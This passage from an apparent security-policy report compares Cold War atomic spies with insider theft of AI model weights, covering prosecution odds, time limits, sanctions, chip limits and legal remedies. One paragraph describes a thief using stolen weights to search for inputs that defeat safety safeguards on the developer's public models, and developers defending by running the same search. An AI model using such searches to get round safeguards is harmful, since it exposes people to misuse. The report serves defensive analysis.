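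Kuznick's own explanation is that the Air Force might have lost Hall's older brother Edward if the FBI had arrested Theodore. Edward was an Air Force officer who designed rocket engines and later created the Minuteman nuclear missile. The dates fit this theory. The FBI interviewed Edward in June 1951. The Air Force soon promoted him, and in October it closed its own inquiry into his loyalty. Four months later, the FBI gave up its active investigation of Theodore. However, no known document shows that the Air Force asked the FBI to stop.

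The theory also doesn't explain why prosecutors still did not charge Edward's brother after Edward retired from the Air Force in 1959. They still had time, because wartime espionage carried the death penalty and American law sets no time limit for charging capital crimes. The FBI was still looking for a witness in 1966. The lack of usable evidence explains why he was not charged either before or after Edward retired, although Edward's importance may have made the FBI more willing to give up in 1952.

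A comparison with Julius Rosenberg supports this. David Greenglass confessed and testified against Rosenberg, whereas Hall, Sax and Glauber all kept quiet. That would explain why only Rosenberg stood trial even though the FBI learned about him and Hall at almost the same time in 1950, a difference that Theoharis (2002) finds puzzling in *The Soviet Espionage Threat*.

### How often punishment followed

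Theoharis names ten people, including Hall, whom American agencies identified as KGB recruits with the help of the decrypted cables. Only four of them (Klaus Fuchs, Harry Gold, Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg) received sentences for espionage that stood. An appeal court overturned Judith Coplon's conviction. Weisband received a year in prison, but only for contempt, after refusing to testify to a grand jury. Joseph York admitted spying and named Weisband, but Theoharis mentions no charge against him. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, and Morris Cohen, an American courier, escaped after Kim Philby warned them.

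Ten well-known cases suggest a 40 per cent chance of punishment after identification, but they are a poor sample, and the true rate was probably much lower. According to the Washington Examiner's *OUTED FROM THE COLD*, the government left scores of other spies unprosecuted to keep Venona secret.

A potential spy reading the newspapers would not have known this. In 1990, the public had heard of only three of the seven atomic spies compared earlier, and courts had sent all three to prison. Punishment therefore looked certain, although the other four had escaped it. By hiding these failures, official secrecy may have made the threat of punishment more effective until the 1990s, when the released cables showed that Hall had gone free.

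### Penalties and time limits for stealing weights

An insider who steals a private company's secrets in the United States would most likely be charged under the Economic Espionage Act. In *AI Integrity*, a report mainly about secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name this law for cases involving foreign governments and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for most others. The Economic Espionage Act also covers ordinary trade secret theft, which prosecutors can charge without showing any link to a foreign state.

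| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage | The thief knew or intended that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | 15 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | The thief meant someone other than the owner to profit, and knew or intended that the owner would suffer | 10 years |
| Obtaining information by computer fraud | The thief entered a computer, or part of one, without permission | 5 years for a serious first offence |

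The computer fraud law may not cover theft by an engineer whose job gives him access to the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they have permission to open. The trade secrets law also covers theft by people who have such permission.

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. Each of Linwei Ding's seven remaining convictions carried up to ten years, but the judge gave him one day less than twelve months in total. If the insider in the earlier example expects a sentence of one year instead of ten years, the expected penalty with a five-year lag falls from one year to about five weeks.

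For all three offences, prosecutors normally have five years from the crime to bring charges. A long detection lag therefore helps the thief much more than the discount factor alone implies, because the chance of punishment may drop to almost nothing after five years. Officials took longer than five years to identify at least three of the seven atomic spies (Oscar Seborer, George Koval and Melita Norwood). If those three had stolen trade secrets under today's law, prosecutors would probably have been too late to charge them with the original theft.

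The limitations period pauses while a suspect is a fugitive, and a court can pause it for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad. In a conspiracy, it usually starts with the last act, so an insider who keeps helping a foreign buyer can be prosecuted for longer. The Economic Espionage Act also makes it a crime to possess a trade secret knowing it was stolen, so prosecutors might still be able to charge a thief who kept the file.

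Espionage laws allow much longer sentences, and in some cases there is no time limit on prosecution. But these laws protect information about national defence, and it is unclear whether the weights of a commercial model would count.

### Flight, conviction and secret evidence

A thief who goes undetected for a year can resign, sell his house and leave the country without attracting attention. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China. Arthur Adams, the Soviet agent who had met the chemist Clarence Hiskey, reached the Soviet Union even though the FBI was shadowing him. Joel Barr, an engineer identified in the decrypted cables as a Soviet agent, lived there for more than three decades and then returned to the United States. The Moscow Times mentions him as someone the government could not easily prosecute.

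An engineer who leaves the country may avoid prison, but he still loses a lot if he can never safely visit his parents or work for an American company. That prospect is a stronger deterrent for someone who wants to stay than for someone who already planned to move.

People who steal for a cause may accept a penalty that would stop someone who steals for money. Hall wanted to end the American monopoly on the bomb, and Norwood had no regrets after half a century. An activist who publishes weights on principle might even want to be identified. But ideological thieves can still fear punishment. Hall denied everything to the FBI, and according to The Nation he moved to England partly to avoid its attention.

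A government might learn about stolen weights through an intercepted message or an informant inside the rival company, and then face the same difficulty the FBI did in 1951. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets judges approve summaries of secret documents for use at trial. It does not force a government to expose an informant, and prosecutors may drop a case to protect one.

The company's own records could solve this problem. An access log or a camera recording is ordinary evidence that prosecutors can show to a jury, and Los Alamos had nothing similar on Hall. If a secret source names an employee, investigators can search the logs for proof of the copying, which prosecutors can then use without mentioning the source in court. But if the company deletes its logs after one year and the tip comes after three, the government may know who took the weights and be unable to convict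 him. A company that wants its employees to fear prosecution should keep these records for at least the five years that prosecutors have to bring charges.

### What the Soviet Union paid

A state that sponsors a theft faces different penalties from the insider who carries it out. The insider can go to prison, but the state's leaders may be willing to lose an agent.

The Soviet Union paid very little for the atomic secrets. In 1944 the KGB's New York office proposed paying Fuchs 500 dollars for half a year's work, according to a cable that Benson reproduces. Moscow lost a network of agents in the arrests of 1950, but several of them had already handed over the important information. A grand jury indicted Anatoly Yakovlev, the KGB officer who handled the Rosenbergs and received reports from Sax, but he had left the United States in 1946.

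The Soviet Union also paid for a long arms race, but the arms race was mainly a response to its having the bomb. The United States would have responded in much the same way if Soviet scientists had designed the bomb on their own.

Fear of exposure made the KGB more careful, but it kept spying. In July 1945 Moscow complained to the New York station about an incident involving another physicist that it believed had compromised Hall. It blamed Yakovlev's poor work, demanded a telegram after every meeting with an atomic source and told the station to look for safe flats near the weapons sites.

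### Whether accusations restrain states

The best-known modern test began in May 2014, when the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. None of them has stood trial. In 2015 the US government prepared sanctions over commercial hacking, and that September President Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support such hacking. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests and found that their intrusions had fallen sharply since mid-2014.

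The timing is consistent with deterrence, but FireEye also credited a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces and the publicity about earlier hacking. The agreement cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. China's hackers may also have become fewer but more skilled, in which case a security company would have detected a smaller share of their activity.

Any restraint by China did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had allegedly continued into that year, and American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) argued that charging people the United States could not arrest had failed to stop the theft and might even have advertised American weakness. It is hard to be sure the charges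 had no effect, because nobody knows how much China would have stolen without them.

An indictment can still lead to an officer's arrest if he travels. In 2018, Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to obtain aviation secrets, and extradited him to the United States. A court sentenced him to twenty years in 2022, but he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

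Banerjee and Aarne believe fear of attribution restrains states, because a state caught attacking American companies risks diplomatic consequences and retaliation. They also consider states the most likely attackers of AI systems. Both views can be right if this fear makes states choose their targets and methods more carefully, as the KGB did in 1945.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the fear may not be enough. Suppose that stealing a model saves a state $500 million in development costs. The state expects a 20 per cent chance that a victim will publicly prove its involvement after five years, and it discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year. If the resulting sanctions would cost it $1 billion, the expected cost today is

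0.20 × $1 billion × 0.9⁵ = $118 million.

The sanctions would have to cost about $4.2 billion before the theft stopped being worthwhile. If proof came after one year instead of five, $2.8 billion would be enough.

Proving a state's involvement is also harder than proving an insider's guilt, as Ding's overturned convictions for economic espionage show. A state can claim its agent was a greedy employee who acted alone. If a government has only secret evidence to the contrary, it may be unable to persuade its allies to join sanctions.

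Foreign companies are probably easier to deter than intelligence services. A company that sells products abroad, borrows from foreign banks or buys American chips would have a lot to lose if investigators found stolen weights in its models. An intelligence service that uses stolen weights only on its own machines has no customers or foreign lenders to lose. Even so, the American agencies' 2026 advisory suggests that at least one Chinese company kept distilling new American models after the White House publicly accused the industry of it.

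## What can be remedied once the theft is discovered?

Exposing Klaus Fuchs let the British and American governments end his access to new secrets, work out what they had lost and tighten their vetting, but punishing him did not recover the bomb design he had given away. An AI company that discovers a theft of weights can take the same steps, and it can also sue a rival that uses the stolen weights. How much this helps depends on how soon it discovers the theft and what the thief wants the weights for.

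### What exposing Fuchs achieved

Fuchs was still working at Harwell in early 1950. By his own account he had stopped passing information about a year earlier, so removing him may not have interrupted anything. But he might have started again. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes a temporary break in his contact with Soviet intelligence in early 1947.

Earlier discovery would have allowed governments to cut off more of Fuchs's access. On 3 February 1950 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, reported in a note held by the Truman Library (1950) that Fuchs had returned to the United States as late as 1947 for conferences at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The commission had bypassed the regular security channels and had not told the FBI. By then Moscow had had the implosion design for more than two years, but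 a government that knew about Fuchs could at least have kept him out of those meetings.

His confession also allowed a damage assessment. The commission announced that he had had access to "a wide area of the most vital weapons and information", according to Papers Past's *Official U.S. Discussions*, a newspaper report from that week. To learn how much of this he had passed on, the governments had to ask him, and he lied to the FBI about at least one important idea for the hydrogen bomb. An AI company could assess the damage more easily in one respect, because it still has the original file and can test exactly what a copy can do, but it would also need to find out who has the copy.

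The British government responded with positive vetting for people in atomic work. Officials actively investigated their backgrounds instead of only checking existing records. Kassimeris and Price explain that the government wanted to show the Americans that Britain took security seriously.

The response to the theft also harmed innocent people. On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists and see how they reacted. It watched his closest colleagues for years, and the new rules kept some scientists out of secret work. Genia Peierls, whose family had taken Fuchs in as a lodger, wrote to him in custody that scientists would now be suspected "not only by officials but by their own friends". Some of this suspicion was older than the case, since Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers over communist connections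 in 1948. The new vetting could protect later secrets, but the implosion design had been stolen five years earlier.

### The cost to British-American cooperation

Talks between Britain, the United States and Canada on atomic cooperation were suspended after police arrested Fuchs. Historians disagree about how much the case mattered. Kassimeris and Price call its effect on British-American relations "hugely detrimental", whereas *What's the context* concludes that it did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. It adds that American complaints about British security carried less weight once it emerged that there were American spies too.

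The United States had restricted what it shared long before anyone suspected Fuchs. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, made passing on restricted atomic data punishable by death. That year Truman also told the British prime minister that he had never agreed to help Britain build a plutonium reactor.

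Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, wrote *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* a few years after Fuchs's arrest, probably for the Bermuda Conference of December 1953. He explains that an agreement of January 1948 still governed cooperation and that the two countries continued to exchange information in nine areas. He blames the 1946 law for American restrictiveness and does not mention Fuchs. He knew about the case, because Acheson had addressed the note about the 1947 visit to him. But his silence is only weak evidence, since he was summarising formal agreements and had no particular reason to discuss a spy.

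Britain therefore probably lost an improvement in cooperation that it had hoped for, but little of the cooperation it already had. It tested its own bomb in 1952, and the two countries resumed close cooperation on weapons only in 1958, though nobody can say how much sooner they would have done so without Fuchs.

If an AI company announces a theft, cloud providers, customers or governments may similarly become less willing to trust it with their secrets. This gives the company a reason to keep quiet, although some of the remedies below work only if other people know about the theft.

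### Why weights cannot be revoked

A stolen password stops working when its owner changes it, because the thief has to present it to a computer that the owner controls. Stolen model weights can't be revoked this way, because the thief can run them on his own chips, and nothing the company does to its own copy changes his. The company could write software that checks for a licence before running the model, but the thief can write his own software to run the weights without that check.

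The company has more control if the thief took only an encrypted file, but it must keep him from ever getting the key. This may mean replacing keys and passwords that he could have seen. Changing the key achieves nothing once he has a decrypted copy.

To run the model, the thief also needs its architecture, the design that determines how the numbers fit together. According to a report on securing weights (RAND, 2024), he might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The size and arrangement of the blocks of numbers reveal how many layers the model has and how wide they are.

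The weights can also reveal to the thief some of the innovations the developer used to create or improve them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out. Better methods can be worth more than a single model. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A rival that learned methods one year ahead of that trend could train a model of a given quality with roughly a third of the computing, and could keep using those methods after the stolen model was obsolete.

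How much a thief could learn this way is uncertain. The weights result from training but contain no direct record of the training data, its order or the experiments that failed. An insider who also took code and documents would learn far more.

The thief may also learn how to attack the developer's other models. He can use the stolen weights to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, making millions of attempts without being banned. Some of those inputs may also work on the developer's public models, because developers often build several models from the same base or train them in similar ways. The developer can respond by running the same search on its own copy of the weights and strengthening the safeguards of the models it still controls.

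### Court orders and damages

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue whoever took or used its secrets. A judge can forbid a rival from using the weights. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can also order officers to seize property without warning the defendant, which might allow them to recover a drive before an insider hands it over.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models that it had developed with its users' photographs. Everalbum had agreed to a settlement, but a judge who ordered an unwilling company abroad to delete stolen weights would have no way to check whether it had kept a hidden copy. An intelligence service would ignore the order. Even a company within the court's reach may deny that its model contains the stolen weights, so the owner will probably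 need a technical test to prove that the model was derived from them.

Damages can cover the owner's losses, the thief's gains or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Damages are of little use against an insider, however. An engineer with $2 million who stole a model that cost $500 million to develop could repay only 0.4 per cent of that cost.

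A rival company can pay much more. In 2008, engineers left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took source code and thousands of documents with them. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a jury in Chicago awarded it $764.6 million, which the courts later reduced. The trial judge declined to ban the radios and ordered Hytera to pay a royalty instead. A lawsuit can therefore recover money years after a theft, but the twelve years between this theft and the verdict are far longer than any AI model is likely to stay ahead.

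### Removing published copies

If the thief posts the weights online, the company can ask websites to take them down, as Meta did after LLaMA leaked. RAND describes LLaMA, and arguably Mistral's leaked model, as "irreversibly leaked", because people who have already downloaded the files can share them again. If 500 people download a model before the first website removes it, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of posting it elsewhere, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent.

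Removal would be more useful against a leading model of 2026 than it was against LLaMA, which some people could run on a home computer. A model with one trillion parameters needs around 20 expensive chips, so most users would depend on a company to run it for them. Reputable companies would probably refuse to run it once they knew it was stolen. Those who could still run it privately would include criminal groups and governments, which are more dangerous than ordinary users.

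### Sanctions and limits on chips

A government can freeze a company's assets, forbid its own citizens to trade with the company or refuse it licences to buy advanced chips. These measures can hurt a rival that sells stolen capabilities on a large scale, but can do much less about a small group that uses the capabilities in secret.

Suppose 20 chips running a stolen model produce 10,000 tokens a second. If 200 intelligence analysts each use one million tokens a day, spread evenly over the day, they need only about 2,300 tokens a second. If a rival sells that same daily amount to each of one million customers, it needs about 11.6 million tokens a second and more than 23,000 chips. A limit on chips could prevent the commercial service, but no realistic limit would stop a government from getting 20 chips.

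Running the model for the analysts would also be cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the analysts' use would cost less than $1,000 a day. Newer models may cost more or less to run, but the bill would have to be thousands of times larger to deter an intelligence service.

Chip limits work slowly as well. They reduce future purchases but do not remove chips that the thief already owns.

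### Stopping the next copy

Closing an insider's accounts is worthwhile however late the theft is discovered, because it stops him from using them to steal later models. If a company finishes a new model every three months, an insider who steals one and goes unnoticed for ten months has time to steal three more. In four years, he could steal sixteen after the first. His newest weights would then be less than three months old, so a discovery four years after his first theft would still come soon after his latest one.

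The company also has to look for other ways to get into its systems, such as passwords he knew, accounts he created or a colleague who helped him. It can then make copying harder for everyone by limiting access and outgoing traffic. As with positive vetting, these changes protect only models that haven't been stolen yet.

### Detection lag and useful life

The Soviet Union needed nearly four and a half years to turn the implosion design into a tested bomb, because its engineers had to produce plutonium and build the device. American codebreakers identified Fuchs four days before the test. If they had caught him in 1945, the United States would have had more than four years' warning that the Soviet Union was working from a proven design.

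If espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two, as Burr estimates, then investigators identified Fuchs at least a year before that advantage ended. No available remedy could have reduced the advantage in the time left, because discovering the theft could not take the design back from the Soviets.

A thief with suitable hardware could run a stolen model within days. The company gets almost no warning before the first use, so it can only try to limit how long the thief benefits. The table is based on the assumption that a model keeps its competitive advantage for six months after the theft.

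| Detection lag | Similar case | Competitive life remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Recorder found at OpenAI | about 181 days, or 99% |
| 10 months | Within the range for Linwei Ding's main uploads at Google | none; it ended 4 months earlier |
| 4 years | Implosion design | none; it ended 3 years 6 months earlier |

Six months is an assumption, but AI models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI found that 17 models held first place on its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Before them, GPT-4 had led for 352 days. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since then, at 98 days.

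Seven weeks is probably too short for most thefts. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Some leading models also lost first place to a newer model from the same developer, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its o3-pro in August 2025. A rival that could match neither model would still have gained from stealing o3-pro.

The advantage lasts longer for a thief who starts further behind. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Six months is therefore a reasonable middle value for how long a stolen model stays competitive. If it stays competitive for only seven weeks, discovering the theft after two days would still leave 47 of the 49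 days. If it stays competitive for 14 months, discovery after ten months would leave four months. A detection lag of four years would leave nothing under any of these assumptions.

The developer can shorten the thief's advantage by releasing a better model or cutting its prices, even if it does not know who the thief is. But a developer that hurries a release may skip some safety tests.

### When an outdated model is still dangerous

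A criminal group doesn't need the best model in the world to break into a hospital's computers. It needs one that is good enough to defeat that hospital's defences. The useful life of stolen weights therefore depends on what the thief wants to do with them:

- A company that sells a public service loses its advantage when customers can get something better, perhaps within weeks.
- A hacker can use the weights until his targets have fixed the flaws that the model can find, which may take years on old equipment.
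- Someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use them indefinitely, because the biology does not change when a new model comes out.

This is a good objection to treating six months as the useful life of every stolen model. The table measures competitive advantage, and a model that no longer gives any advantage may be as dangerous as it was on the day of the theft.

The theft of a model's weights adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable model. If an open-weight model could give the same help with a cyberattack on a hospital seven months later, deleting the stolen copy after that would not make the hospital much safer. But the stolen copy could remain unusually dangerous for years if it has abilities that open models lack, for instance because their developers removed dangerous material from the training data.

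Stronger defences can reduce the danger from a stolen model. The developer still has the original and can use it to look for the same software flaws that the thief would find, then report them to the people who can fix them. Governments can ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more carefully. Neither step will cover everything, since the thief may use the model in ways the developer did not foresee, and many organisations are slow to install fixes.

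### What has to happen early

Speed matters most while the insider still has the only stolen copy, because police who reach him then can prevent the damage. Later, they can recover his drive and still not know how many copies exist. The FBI searched for Wen Ho Lee's missing tapes years after he had made most of them, and failed to find them.

| Remedy | After 2 days | After 10 months | After 4 years |
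|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the only copy | Possible if the insider has not passed it on | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Court order against a rival | Could protect most of the advantage | Could stop continued use and sales | Useful mainly against newer models built on the weights |
| Damages | Available, though losses may still be small | Available | Available if the suit is in time and the defendant can pay |
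| Sanctions and chip limits | Could prevent a large commercial service | Could limit its growth | Mainly a punishment |
| Closing the insider's access | Prevents further thefts | Prevents further thefts | Prevents further thefts if he is still there |
| Strengthening defences | Could prevent much of the misuse | Still useful | Useful against dangers that last |

A long lag is less likely to prevent a suit for damages than a criminal prosecution. Prosecutors normally have five years from the crime to bring charges, but the 2016 Act gives the owner three years to sue from the date it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable care. A company that learns of a theft after six years may therefore still be able to sue. But if its own logs contained clear evidence that nobody read, the rival will argue that the three years started much earlier.

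Better defences can protect against a stolen model even if nobody detects the theft. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. Anthropic had also given selected partners early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could fix bugs before such a model became public. Once a system is updated, a stolen copy can no longer exploit the flaws they fixed.
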